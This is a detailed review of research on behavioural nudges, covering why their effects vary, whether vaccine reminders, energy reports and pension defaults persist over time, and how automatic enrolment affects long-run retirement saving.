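In early 2021, text reminders raised COVID-19 vaccinations among patients of UCLA Health, a large California health system. When other researchers later sent similar texts to unvaccinated adults in Rhode Island, they detected no effect. Both trials were large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Saccardo and colleagues found that such contrasts are common, and they attribute this one partly to the trials reaching different people and measuring different outcomes.

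### How wide the range is

Assuming severe publication bias, the 2025 review by Szaszi and colleagues estimates that the average effect is d = 0.08 and that 95% of true effects lie between d = −0.92 and d = 1.08. At the invented firm where 20% of employees would join the savings plan without a nudge, an average nudge would raise enrolment to about 22%. A nudge at the bottom of the range would cut it to under 5%, and one at the top would raise it to about 64%.

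The range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.51. If effects follow a normal curve, about 44% of nudges would do the opposite of what their designers intended, and about 20% would have an effect above 0.5.

The range is probably too wide for most practical purposes. Uneven publication bias may have produced much of that width, and the shape of the curve is in dispute. The range also applies to a nudge whose type and setting are unknown, since the data include everything from pasta portions to bedtime texts. For an official rewriting a letter, the nudge units' record is a better guide, and no more than a quarter of its estimates were negative.

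### Why effects are hard to predict

A moderator is any feature of the people, the nudge or the setting that changes the size of the effect. Szaszi and colleagues list eight for defaults, including how much the subject matters to the person, how easy switching seems, and how much attention the person can spare. Eight moderators can combine in 247 ways (28 pairs, 56 triples and so on), too many for any single trial to test, and a ninth would bring the total to 502.

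The way a message is delivered can matter as much as its content. In one case, a letter about paying tax had more effect when a tax officer handed it over than when it came by post. Results also depend on how researchers design their experiments. When separate teams designed experiments to test the same five hypotheses, they found effects in opposite directions for several of them.

It is less clear how often hidden moderators explain a failed replication. Among 100 repeated psychology experiments, findings were less likely to replicate if independent raters had judged them sensitive to time, culture or place. But other large replication projects found no sign of hidden moderators.

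### The piranha argument

*The piranha problem* (Tosh, Greengard and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that many nudges have large, dependable effects. Large effects on the same behaviour would interfere with one another, as piranhas in a small tank would eat each other.

Their example is a 1996 experiment in which students unscrambled sentences containing words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "lonely", and then walked away 13% more slowly than other students. A later attempt to repeat the result failed. But suppose it were true, and that 100 equally trivial stimuli each had an effect of that size. On a logarithmic scale, each one changes walking speed by ln(1.13), or 0.122. If a stimulus is present half the time, it contributes a standard deviation of half that, 0.061. Independent stimuli add up as the square root of their number, so together they give

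0.061 × √100 = 0.61.

Since e^0.61 is about 1.8, people would often walk nearly twice as fast as usual, or just over half as fast, for reasons they hadn't noticed. People do not behave like this, so most such effects must be much smaller, or there must be far fewer of them.

Independent influences cannot together explain more than 100% of the variation in a behaviour. An influence that reaches half the population with a d of 0.43, the published average for nudges, explains about 4.4% of the variation, so at most 22 influences of that size could act independently on one behaviour. At a d of 0.05, the figure for the nudge units' letters, the limit would be about 1,600.

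Many large effects could still coexist if they depended heavily on one another. Tosh and colleagues point out that an effect of 13% in one experiment might be −18% in another context, or 2% when some unnoticed factor was present. This would explain why a nudge works in one place and fails in another, but it would make any single trial a poor guide to the nudge's effect elsewhere.

Tosh and colleagues caution that researchers cannot apply the theorems directly to data, and that the theorems do not refute any particular finding. The theorems also limit only influences that vary from person to person. A default that is the same for every employee explains none of the differences between them, so a firm could still move enrolment a long way by changing it.

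### People who were close to acting

Saccardo and colleagues examined 245 comparisons between a nudge and a control group, drawn from 123 trials of many kinds of nudge, to find which conditions predict the size of the effect. Effects in percentage points tended to be larger where more people acted without a nudge, up to about 30%, and smaller above that. The researchers suggest that a light nudge can overcome forgetfulness or a small hassle, which helps only people who have some intention to act. Where nearly everyone already acts, a nudge can add few more people.

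Part of this pattern is arithmetic. Suppose a nudge multiplies everybody's odds of acting by 1.2. It raises the share who act by 0.4 percentage points where 2% would act anyway, 4.0 points where 30% would, 4.5 where half would, and 1.5 where 90% would. The effect would therefore rise and then fall with the share who would act anyway, even if the nudge changed everybody's inclination by the same amount. Reluctant people may respond less just because they are further from the point at which they would act, rather than because they are immune to the nudge.

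The UCLA Health trials are more informative because patients got the same kind of reminder. The first reminder, tested on 187,134 patients, raised vaccinations at UCLA Health by 2.8 percentage points within four weeks. The effect was larger on dates when more of the patients who got no text went on to get vaccinated, and among patients who had had a recent flu shot. Patients in Republican-leaning counties responded little or not at all. A second reminder, tested on 149,720 patients who had still neither booked nor received a first dose, added only 0.8 percentage points.

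The Rhode Island researchers sent their texts one to two months after the vaccine became available to all adults there, when the most eager people had already had it. Among people who got no text, only 2% had a first dose during the study, compared with 31% in California.

Researchers have found a similar contrast with messages telling people that a government benefit already belonged to them. Among people using a website to get another benefit, these messages raised the share who started a claim by up to 8.9 percentage points. Among people whom officials had picked out from income records, the rise was 0.17 points, but this was a relative increase of about a third because only 0.5% of the control group in that setting started a claim.

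### When people change only the place or the date

The two vaccine studies also counted different things. The Rhode Island researchers counted doses given anywhere in the state, while the first report from UCLA Health counted only appointments and doses at UCLA Health. Saccardo and colleagues later obtained California's immunisation records and compared several measures of the same reminder:

| Had a first dose | Without the reminder | Increase from the reminder |
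|---|---|---|
| At UCLA Health within four weeks | 10.6% | 2.8 points |
| At UCLA Health within eight weeks | 13.4% | 2.8 points |
| Anywhere in California within four weeks | 30.2% | 1.0 point |
| Anywhere in California within eight weeks | 38.8% | 0.5 points |

About two-thirds of the four-week increase in vaccinations at UCLA Health apparently came from people who would otherwise have been vaccinated elsewhere. Some of the rest would have been vaccinated within another month, and the remaining half a percentage point is not statistically significant. Earlier vaccination was valuable in early 2021, but it is different from persuading people who would have stayed unvaccinated.

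Across the 123 trials, effects were about four points larger when researchers could have missed people doing the same thing in other ways, and about seven points larger when they stopped counting within a week. The trials differed in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than the vaccine records. Academics used such narrow measures more often than government agencies and tended to study more motivated people. Allowing for these differences cut the gap between academic and government results from 5.7 points to 3.0. The differences seem to explain part of the gap even after a correction for publication bias.

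This kind of substitution doesn't always happen. Saccardo and colleagues found no sign of it in a later study of COVID-19 boosters among 314,824 UCLA Health patients. The texts directed people to CVS, where most of them would probably have gone anyway.

### Reminders to nearly three million people

*Targeting Behavioral Interventions Based on Past Behavior* (Brody, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's behaviour in the previous year shows which nudge they need. The largest experiment covered 2,980,249 people and used texts from an American pharmacy chain. A reminder to book a flu shot raised vaccination by about one percentage point among people who had got a flu shot the year before. It produced no significant increase among the others, according to *Does One Size Fit All for Behavioral Interventions?*, a summary by BCFG, the research group behind the study. A short text with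 information about the vaccine had no effect on either group.

A one-point effect is small, but text messages are cheap to send. UCLA Anderson Review's *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Nudges* reports that every $100 spent on reminding people who had been vaccinated before produced about 55 extra shots.

Information had looked more promising in two smaller studies. In an online study of 2,602 people, two-minute videos raised the share who said they intended to get a flu shot by nearly 13 percentage points among those who had skipped the previous year's, and hardly at all among the rest. Brody and colleagues then texted some of 14,760 patients with upcoming doctor's appointments. A video correcting misconceptions raised vaccination by 3.8 percentage points among those who had skipped the last shot and watched it. That figure excludes everyone who ignored the link, and the difference in the video's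 effect between people who had gotten the last shot and those who had skipped it was not statistically significant.

The plain reminder also did better in the doctors' offices, where it added 3.8 points among patients who had been vaccinated before. Those patients already had an appointment, and the text came from their own doctor, while the pharmacy's customers still had to book. The pharmacy also insisted on giving the information in a brief text instead of a video. Brody and colleagues suggest that these differences may explain the results, but they did not test them separately.

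### Do nudges mainly help people do what they already want?

Reminders work best on people who have done the same thing before or who belong to groups that are keen to do it, so they seem to affect mostly people who are already inclined to act. Saccardo and colleagues draw the same conclusion about nudges more generally, and they think it should ease the worry that nudges push people into choices they don't want.

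The evidence on defaults is more mixed. In the Afghan savings experiment, among employees who received no matching payment, the default added 47 savers per hundred. The firm later made everyone choose whether to save. Judging by the choices of those who had started at zero, roughly 33 of the 47 would have agreed to save if asked. The other 14 apparently went along with something they would not have chosen, although circumstances may have changed in the months between.

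Framing effects are even harder to describe as helping people get what they want. People who switch programmes when the outcomes are described as the number who die rather than the number saved may have had no settled preference to begin with.

The trials also provide little evidence about nudging people toward things they don't want, because health systems and agencies were mostly promoting things that many people already approved of, such as flu shots and student aid. If a text reminder has no effect on people who distrust a vaccine, that is some evidence that such people are hard to sway by text, but it doesn't show whether other methods would work.

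### What better prediction could be worth

Szaszi and colleagues also read the wide range of effects optimistically. If some nudges have large effects in some settings, someone who could predict which ones would work could use only those.

A calculation illustrates how much that might be worth. Suppose true effects follow a normal curve with an average (μ) of 0.08 and a standard deviation (σ) of 0.51, and a steerer knows each effect beforehand and skips the negative ones. Counting each skipped nudge as zero, the average effect is

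μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ) = 0.08 × 0.562 + 0.51 × 0.394 ≈ 0.25,

where Φ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given point and φ is the curve's height there. About 56% of the nudges have a positive effect, averaging 0.44, and the rest contribute nothing. In the savings firm, enrolment would rise from 20% to about 28%, instead of 22% for someone who used every nudge.

Imperfect forecasts are worth much less:

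| Correlation between forecast and true effect | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.25 |

In the megastudies, neither experts nor lay people could pick the best message, which suggests that human forecasters belong in the upper half of this table.

The result depends heavily on the assumed distribution of effects. If few nudges truly backfire, skipping the bad ones helps less. Maier and colleagues estimated an average effect of 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.32, and with those figures even perfect forecasts would raise the average only to about 0.15.

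The calculation also concerns variation between studies, not between people. A reminder might have no average effect in any city because it helps half the residents and annoys the other half. Studies would then show no variation, yet someone who knew which residents it helped could gain a lot by targeting them. Another reminder might work well in one city and badly in the next but affect everyone within each city equally, so knowing more about individuals would add nothing. Researchers have to look at how individuals respond to find out what targeting by person can achieve.

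### Targeting people without generative AI

Tailoring nudges to broad demographic groups seems to be of little use. In a randomised trial, Reddinger, Levine and Charness (*Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, 2022) found no evidence that tailoring messages this way would raise vaccination.

More detailed records can help an organisation decide whom to nudge. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) studied texts and emails reminding New York community-college students to renew their applications for federal aid. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who filed by the priority deadline from 37% to 43%. Athey and colleagues estimate that reminding a well-chosen half of the students would have achieved about 75% of that gain, compared with 50% for a random half. Reminding everyone still had the largest effect, so targeting in this case would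 save messages but not increase applications.

The best policy for reminding college students to file gave priority to those with a middling chance of filing and put the least likely last. Reminding the least likely students first, because they appear to need it most, did very poorly. The best policy used a fairly simple model, which predicted each student's chance of filing without a reminder and assumed that the reminder multiplied everyone's odds by the same factor. A more flexible model, which estimated the effect on each type of student directly, did worse because its estimates were noisy.

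Choosing between nudges may also help. *Battling the Coronavirus Infodemic Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria* (2022) used data to choose between treatments such as a nudge to think about accuracy and a set of tips from Facebook. In a sample of 10,531 users, it estimates that giving the accuracy nudge to the people most likely to benefit would improve results by an average of 3.7 percentage points over giving it to the same number of people chosen at random.

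In *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, Shchetkina and Berman (2024) asked how much a sender could gain by choosing which of many messages to send each person. They used data from the Walmart flu megastudy, which tested 22 texts, and another megastudy, which tested 19 texts on 74,811 patients of two health systems, Penn Medicine and Geisinger. They trained five statistical methods on 70% of the people in each study, then tested each method on the rest, using only those who had happened to receive the message it would have picked for them.

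At Walmart, the best single message would have led to a vaccination rate of 31.2%, and the best personalised policy to 32.4%. At Penn and Geisinger, the rates would have been 31.5% and 37.3%. The gains from personalising are equivalent to a d of about 0.03 at Walmart and 0.14 at Penn and Geisinger. Perfect forecasts raised the average by 0.17 in the illustration, although that figure concerned studies, not people.

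The larger gain is uncertain. It comes from the most successful of the five methods, and the other four produced gains of only 1.0 to 3.4 points in the same data. The test also relied on roughly one patient in twenty, those who had received the right message by chance, so each estimate has a standard error of nearly two points. The researchers did not send a new round of personalised texts to check the result.

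Personalisation helps only if different people respond best to different messages. Shchetkina and Berman imagine a shop choosing between texting customers "sale ends today" and "there are only a few items left in stock". If the stock message works better on every customer, the shop should send it to everyone, even if it works far better on some than on others. The shop gains from personalising only if some customers would spend more after the "sale ends today" message.

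What the sender knows about people also matters. Penn and Geisinger had records of smoking, marital status and past flu shots that the Walmart data lacked. When Shchetkina and Berman used only the kinds of information available in both studies, their measure of predictable differences among the Penn and Geisinger patients fell by two-thirds, almost to the Walmart level.

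## How long the effects last

Most of the trials described so far measured what people did within days or weeks of a nudge. The CVS researchers, for example, counted boosters for 30 days. Longer follow-ups are needed to tell whether such effects last. But an effect can outlast a nudge by years even if nobody's preferences have changed, so it matters why it lasted.

### Four patterns

Suppose a utility starts sending households letters that compare their electricity use with their neighbours', and they use less. Several things could happen next:

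- The saving lasts only while the letters keep coming, because people turn off lights when a recent letter has reminded them to.
- The saving survives after the letters stop, because people have got into the habit of turning off lights or have come to care about it.
- The saving lasts because of a single choice that stays in force. Someone who fits an efficient light bulb after one letter uses less electricity for years without thinking about it again.
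- The saving fades even though the letters continue, because people get used to them and stop reading.

Electricity savings suggest a changed habit or preference only if they continue after the letters stop, and even then they could come from a more efficient light bulb, which would produce the same meter readings.

### Home energy reports

Opower, a company that works for utilities, has mailed home energy reports to millions of American households. The reports compare a household's energy use with that of 100 neighbours in similar homes and give tips for saving energy. Allcott and Rogers (2014), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, studied the three longest-running programmes, which covered 234,000 households. The reports went to randomly chosen households and, after about two years, stopped for a random subset of them.

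One of the three utilities had meters that recorded electricity use every day, so the researchers could see how households responded to each report. After each of the first four, households cut their use by nearly 0.2 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day, about as much as three 60-watt bulbs use in an hour. Then they slipped back. Among households that got a report every three months, the saving shrank at a rate of 0.708 kWh a day per year. At that rate, the 0.197 kWh gained from one report would have disappeared in

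0.197 / 0.708 ≈ 0.28 years,

or just over three months, but the next report always arrived first. Four such gains would have added up to 0.79 kWh a day if they had lasted. Just before the fifth report, the actual saving was 0.35.

From the fifth report onwards, households' immediate response to each new report was less than a fifth as large as before. But they were now using less electricity all the time, and their total saving was larger in the second year than in the first at all three utilities.

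The table shows what happened when some households stopped getting reports. Typical use was about 30 kWh a day.

| Utility's region | Saving in second year (kWh a day) | Saving after reports stopped | Saving over the same period if reports continued | Yearly loss after reports stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper Midwest | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| Northwest | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Southwest | 0.84 | 0.63 | 1.01 | 0.09 |

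When the reports stopped after two years, the saving shrank by about 10% to 20% a year, four to eight times more slowly than it had between the early reports. At that rate it would disappear in five to ten years, but the data end less than three years after the reports stopped.

Households that kept getting reports saved 50% to 60% more than those that no longer did, so part of the effect did depend on the letters. There was little sign that it wore off with repetition. The saving appeared to keep growing at the two utilities that sent reports as often as before, and it slipped at the third, which had cut them to two a year. Repeated nudges also seem to keep working on people who file their taxes late, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Are Repeat Nudges Effective?*

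The programmes saved each household $100 to $149 worth of electricity over four to five years. Regulators had typically assumed that savings would end when the reports stopped, which would have put the figure at only $41 to $63.

### Habits or light bulbs

Allcott and Rogers checked the records of utilities' rebate schemes, which cover things like insulation and efficient refrigerators, for purchases of new equipment. At the south-western utility, 48 in every 1,000 households that got reports joined a scheme, compared with 44 among those without reports. The recorded purchases accounted for no more than 2% of the long-run saving. But the records would miss most small purchases, such as light bulbs and draught-proofing, because people don't usually claim rebates for them.

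Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues (2026), in *Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?*, used house moves to separate the effect of equipment from that of habits. When a resident moves out, the reports stop and she takes her habits with her, but equipment such as draught-proofing stays. If the home still uses less electricity under a new resident who never got a report, the equipment is the likely reason.

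The researchers had data from 38 Opower trials, including 139,908 homes whose first resident moved out during the trial. Before the move, homes that got reports used 2.14% less electricity than the comparison homes. After the move, they used 1.11% less. So

1.11 / 2.14 ≈ 52%

of the saving stayed with the home, and the other 48% left with the resident. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 78%.

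The method assumes that the reports did not affect who moved out or in, and that the equipment stayed behind. Residents who got reports moved out at almost exactly the same rate as those who didn't. If some movers took their efficient bulbs with them, the true share due to equipment is higher than 52%.

Differences between types of home also fit the explanation. The figures below compare an owner-occupied, gas-heated home that used more electricity than its neighbours with homes that differ from it in only one feature.

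| Type of home | Saving before the move | Saving after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Owner-occupied, gas heating, high use | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| With electric heating instead | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| Rented instead | 2.3% | None detectable |
| With lower use than its neighbours instead | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Draught-proofing saves much more electricity in a home with electric heating, where the saving was large both before and after the move. Tenants have little reason to improve a landlord's windows, and the saving ended when they left.

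Brandon and colleagues attribute to habits the 48% of the savings that ended when the resident moved out. But those residents were still getting reports until they moved, and nobody measured their electricity use in their new homes. Some of the 48% may have come from attention to the latest report, which would have faded once the reports stopped.

The researchers also collected earlier studies of messages that compare people with others. On average, 65% of the effect on energy or water use remained a year after the messages stopped. If equipment accounts for 52 of those 65 points, 13 are left for habits. Because the 52-point figure is uncertain, habits could account for anywhere from nothing to about 39 points.

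Where the messages concerned giving to charity, saving money, voting or complying with rules, only 4% of the effect remained after a year. Brandon and colleagues' explanation is that people can fit a device that saves electricity for them, but have to decide again at each election whether to vote. They predict that the effect of a nudge to vote would last longer where people can sign up for postal ballots in all future elections.

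The comparison rests on only twelve estimates, some of them projected from a fitted curve because the original study did not measure the effect at one year. The messages may also have differed in how often people received them. Even so, a drop to 4% is hard to explain if these messages changed what people valued.

### The Swedish pension default

A pension choice can also stay in force for years without any further decision. In 2000, Sweden added individual investment accounts to its state pension and let savers build a portfolio from 456 funds. Anyone who did nothing went into a cheap, globally diversified default fund, but the government also nudged people the other way with an advertising campaign urging them to choose for themselves.

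Henrik Cronqvist, Richard Thaler and Frank Yu studied the choices of all 7.3 million savers from 2000 to 2016. In an excerpt from their paper *When Nudges Are Forever* (2018), published on Oxford Law Blogs, they conclude that the nudges' effects lasted nearly two decades, "if not forever".

At the launch, 67% of savers picked their own funds. The advertising then shrank, and the share among new savers fell to 18% in 2001 and about 1% in 2016, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Policy Makers Should Nudge More*. Most people stayed where they had started. The Decision Lab's *How default retirement funds enact long-lasting financial changes* reports that more than a quarter of those who began in the default fund later chose their own funds, but fewer than 3% of those who began with their own funds moved to the default.

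These results do not come from a randomised trial, and later savers, who were mostly young people and immigrants, might have chosen differently from the first group even with the same advertising. Until 2009, savers who had picked their own funds could not move that money into the default, which partly explains why so few did.

A later event suggests that people stayed in the default fund out of inertia and not because they liked it. In 2010, the government let the fund borrow up to half its value to invest in shares, which made it much riskier. Savers who had wanted the original fund could have switched to one almost identical to it. According to *The lasting impact of pension nudges* (2018), only about 300 in every million did.

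The other event was a scandal at Allra, a company whose funds 123,217 savers had actively chosen. In the week after journalists reported allegations of fraud in January 2017, 1.4% of them sold. By mid-April, after Allra's auditor had reported the company to the authorities and resigned, 32% had left. Even people who had made a deliberate choice seldom reconsidered it.

Cronqvist and his co-authors suspect that nudges last longest "when people are on autopilot", and they caution against generalising from pensions to other nudges. They also recommend a "restart" of the Swedish system, because many savers have not looked at their funds in years. If everyone had to choose again with no default, as staff did at the Afghan employer, their choices would help show how much of the pattern reflects what people want.

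Not every default effect lasts this well: the gains from automatic enrolment at American employers shrank as employees under opt-in caught up.

### When people have to keep making the effort

Exercise is a better test of habit than pension saving, because people have to decide each week whether to go to the gym. In the gym megastudy, 45% of the four-week programmes raised attendance while they ran. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioral science* reports that only 8%, or about four programmes, had a measurable effect after they ended. Chance alone would typically produce one or two such effects.

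Some lasting effects were probably too small to detect. Collins reports in *What we learn when we test everything* that members in the comparison group made 1.48 visits a week, and that the successful programmes added 0.14 to 0.40. If a programme added 0.30 visits and a third of that became habit, the remaining 0.10 would be smaller than any gain that counted as significant during the programme. When the researchers looked only at the successful programmes, they found some carry-over, in about the same proportion as in earlier studies.

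*Defaults at Work* describes an office experiment with a similar result. Researchers tested three versions of a nudge in which they set adjustable desks to standing height once a day. The share of time that staff spent standing reached 4.9%, 11.3% and 18.8%. A week after the researchers stopped, it had fallen to 3.3%, 5.5% and 10.7%, still above where it had started. In an earlier trial, in which researchers adjusted the desks several times a day, standing fell by 23% after two weeks and by 40% after two months. These results suggest that some people had formed a habit but that it was weakening. A week is too short to tell whether any of it would last.

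Repeating a message for a long time doesn't guarantee a habit either. In *Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* (2025), Eßer, Flörchinger and colleagues sent people newsletters with information and support for eating less meat in a 14-month experiment. They found no evidence that participants ate less meat on average. Consumption fell moderately among people who already ate little meat, and the newsletters seemed to work on women but not on men. Differences between subgroups can easily arise by chance when the overall effect is close to zero. Participants also reported their own consumption, so some may have understated it to please the researchers.

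If the subgroup result is real, it fits the pattern in the vaccine trials, where reminders worked best on people already inclined to act. More than a year of newsletters did not sway the people with the strongest meat-eating habits.

### How rarely researchers follow up

According to Behavioral Scientist, relatively few field experiments have measured a nudge's effects more than once. *How Effective is Nudging in the Long Run?* (Mehic, 2026) covers 42 publications and is, by Mehic's account, the first meta-analysis of the long-term effects of environmental nudges. The average effect size was d = 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.41). Effects shrank over time but were still statistically significant up to 60 days after the nudge. Beyond that, they varied more between studies.

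Sixty days is a short time for a change in how people live. The average may also be too high. Researchers have more reason to pay for a follow-up when a nudge worked at first, so studies with long follow-ups may overrepresent successful nudges. Publication bias could inflate the average further, as it may have done in the environmental field studies that Hardaker and colleagues reanalysed.

The trials that DellaVigna and Linos collected also weakly suggest that effects fade. Brandon and colleagues report that each extra day of measurement in those trials was associated with an effect about 0.7% smaller, which would leave almost nothing after a year or two. But the standard error is 0.4, so the true figure could be zero. The calculation also compares different nudges measured over different periods, instead of following the same people over time.

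### Whether training lasts longer than nudging

Some psychologists think governments should put more effort into teaching people to make better decisions. Herzog and Hertwig (2025), in *Boosting*, define a boost as an intervention that improves people's ability to make informed choices in line with their own goals. People have to know what the boost is for and can decline it.

One of their examples is training people to turn medical statistics into counts. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Many people would conclude that a positive result means they are probably ill. The mistake is easier to see with 1,000 people. Ten have the disease, and nine of them test positive. About 50 of the 990 healthy people also test positive. Only nine of the roughly 59 people with a positive result, or about 15%, are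 ill.

Someone who learns this method can use it years later, with a different test and a different doctor. A nudge mostly changes the setting rather than the person's skills, so there is less reason to expect its effect to last once the setting changes back. It is therefore plausible that boosts last longer, but people also forget what they have learned or stop using it.

The evidence does not yet settle how long the effects last. Some boosts use if-then plans, also called implementation intentions, such as "if I have finished dinner, then I will start my homework". *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* combined studies that first measured effects anywhere from the same day to nearly four years later. The effects were not clearly smaller after longer gaps, which might suggest that the plans last. But 35 of the studies measured effects within 24 hours, and those with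 the longest follow-ups usually repeated the training before measuring. The reviewers conclude that nobody yet knows how long the effects of a single session last.

The office experiment compared nudges with a form of training. Staff who received coaching did not stand more, even at the start. Those whose desks the researchers had raised were still standing more a week after the nudges ended than they had before the nudges began. One experiment on desks can't settle the question for boosts in general, and coaching people to stand up may teach them little they did not already know. A better test would randomly assign people to learn a useful skill or to receive a nudge towards the same goal, then end both the training and the nudge and measure what people did a year later.

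## Whether a changed choice changes the outcome

Employers enrol staff automatically so that they will have more money in retirement, and governments presume consent to organ donation so that more patients will get transplants. Researchers usually measure an earlier step, such as how many people are in the plan or on the donor register. In both cases, a default can change that number a lot but the intended outcome much less.

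### Saving at nine firms

Enrolment figures cover only a firm's current employees and leave out what happens to the money afterwards. Choi and colleagues estimated how much automatic policies add to retirement savings in the long run, using nine American firms that changed their plans between 2003 and 2011. Four firms began enrolling new staff automatically. Two that already did so added automatic increases, which raise an employee's contribution by 1% of pay each year, up to a cap, unless she opts out. Three introduced both policies at once. The changes applied only to new staff, so the researchers could compare 62,430 people who joined in the year after a change with 55,937 who joined in the year before.

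Some of these people stayed for months and others for many years, so the researchers compared them using a single number, the equivalent constant contribution rate. They calculated what each employee's account would have held when the employee left if it had earned 5% a year, counting the employer's contributions only if the employee had stayed long enough to keep them. Then they subtracted the share that people with similar balances typically took out in cash. The equivalent rate is the steady percentage of pay that would have produced the same final balance with no employer money and no withdrawals.

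Suppose an employee on $40,000 a year contributes 3% of her pay, or $100 a month, and her employer adds the same. After two years the account holds about $5,030. If she leaves then, and the plan lets employees keep the employer's half only after three years' service, she has $2,515. If she takes half of that in cash, about $1,260 stays in the retirement system. The result is the same as if 1.5% of her pay had gone into the account and stayed there, although 6% was going in while she worked there.

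The effect of a policy is the difference between the average rates of the later and earlier hires. This difference estimates how much more workers would save if every employer adopted the policy and workers behaved the same way in every job.

### From 2.6 points to 0.6

A simpler calculation, closer to what earlier researchers had done, assumes that first-year contributions continue and that 85% of employees accept the automatic increases. It gives an average gain of 2.6% of pay at these nine firms, compared with 0.6% in Choi and colleagues' full calculation. The table shows the gain, as a percentage of pay, after each correction. The last column gives every firm equal weight.

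| Calculation | Enrolment only (4 firms) | Increases only (2 firms) | Both (3 firms) | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, 85% accept increases | 2.2 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| With actual acceptance of the first increase | 2.2 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| With choices over five years | 1.8 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Without the employer money that leavers lose | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Without the cash that leavers withdraw | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

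The first correction accounts for people who reject the increases. The 85% figure came mostly from records that ended before the first increase was due, so it missed anyone who opted out at the last moment. In a larger group of 21 firms, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Some of the others had already reached the cap, but acceptance also fell among employees below it, from 54% to 39%. Many who accepted would probably have raised their contributions about as fast anyway, since average contributions grew at a similar pace among earlier hires, who faced no automatic increases.

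Employees hired before automatic enrolment also caught up with those hired after it. At one firm with a default of 5% of pay, total contributions, including the employer's, were at first higher among the later hires by 2.3% of pay, but the gap had shrunk to 0.6% of pay by the end of the first year. The gap was this small even though more of the later hires were in the plan, so the default had apparently kept some of them below the rate they would have picked. These employees were much less passive than the Swedish savers who left their pension funds alone for years. About half of those still at the four enrolment-only firms after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice since their fourth month.

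At four of the nine firms, employees kept none of the employer's money unless they stayed more than three years. Between 43% and 90% of new staff left within five years, depending on the firm.

Cash withdrawals take the largest amount off the estimate, about 0.8% of pay. On average, people took out 42% of their balances when they left. American law let an employer close a former employee's account without her consent if it held less than $1,000, and accounts that small lost nearly everything. People with between $1,000 and $10,000 took out about half. The later hires lost a bigger share than the earlier ones, by about nine percentage points, mainly because the default had given more of them small balances. (The size of each correction depends partly on the order. Withdrawals would account for even more of the fall if the researchers had subtracted them first.)

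Nine firms is a small sample, and Choi and colleagues warn that a larger one could give a substantially different answer. Acceptance of automatic increases is higher in plans run by the investment company Vanguard, at 63% for the first two increases and 60% for the third. With those rates, the gain from increases alone rises from 0.2% to 0.9% of pay, and the average for all nine firms to about 0.8%. These estimates are generous because they assume that none of the extra people who accept would have raised their contributions on their own. The losses when people change jobs don't seem limited to these firms. Alight, which administers plans for more than two million people, reports that 40% of departing workers cash out their entire balance.

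A gain of 0.6% of pay is still worth having. At the four enrolment-only firms, it was about a fifth of what earlier hires had been saving. But enrolment rose by up to 72 percentage points at those firms, which on its own would suggest a far larger gain in saving.

### Saving over a working life

The effect also faded in the records from more than 100 American plans and a representative British panel used in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025). Automatic enrolment clearly raised contributions after 12 months, but by 36 months the average increase in savings was modest. In Choukhmane's 2019 draft, the median employee under opt-in had, within three years, contributed as much in total as the median employee under automatic enrolment.

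No study has yet followed workers from automatic enrolment at 25 to retirement, so Choukhmane simulated it with the life-cycle model that puts the cost of switching at about $250. The 2019 version predicts a negligible effect on retirement wealth for most people. It predicts a larger effect for people with the lowest lifetime earnings, because $250 is a larger share of their pay and so more of an obstacle to joining a plan. This fits the 2025 article's finding that automatic enrolment makes savings less unequal but adds little to the average.

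Choukhmane reaches similar conclusions to Choi's team, but for partly different reasons. In Choukhmane's model, people who start late make up for it by contributing more later. At the nine firms Choi's team studied, this catching up explains some of the fall in the effect, but forfeited employer money and cash withdrawals explain more. Their agreement is therefore better evidence for the size of the long-run effect than for its cause.

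People can also offset a default in their next job. Britain introduced compulsory automatic enrolment in stages from 2012, starting with the largest employers, so for some years workers could move from a firm that enrolled them to one that did not yet have to. Choukhmane's *Online Appendix for Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* compares these workers with others who joined the same employer in the same year from a firm not yet covered by the law. Those whose last employer had enrolled them were 12.8 percentage points less likely to join the new employer's plan (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 24 points). There was no such difference when the new employer also enrolled people automatically.

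People who had been automatically enrolled by one employer were less likely to join the next employer's plan. If automatic enrolment had taught them to save, they should have been more likely to join. Choukhmane's preferred explanation is that they already had some savings and felt less need for more, but they may have expected the new employer to enrol them soon. The drop in participation was about 7.5 points among people whose new employer was not due to start automatic enrolment within a year and 19 points among the rest, which suggests that expectations mattered. Neither the smaller drop nor the difference between the two drops is statistically significant, so the data can't show how much each explanation contributes.

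### Offsets outside the plan

A pension balance can also grow while the rest of a household's finances get worse. Choi and colleagues cite an estimate by John Beshears and co-authors that extra unsecured debt, such as credit card borrowing, offsets about 20% of the pension saving that automatic enrolment creates. The same employees became more likely to have a mortgage and less likely to get into financial distress, so the borrowing was not necessarily a sign of trouble. Derby, Mackie and Mortenson found no sign that the spouses of automatically enrolled employees cut their own retirement contributions. In a review of this research, Reuter concludes that the long-run effect on savings is smaller than the short-run effect and that debt finances some of the extra saving.

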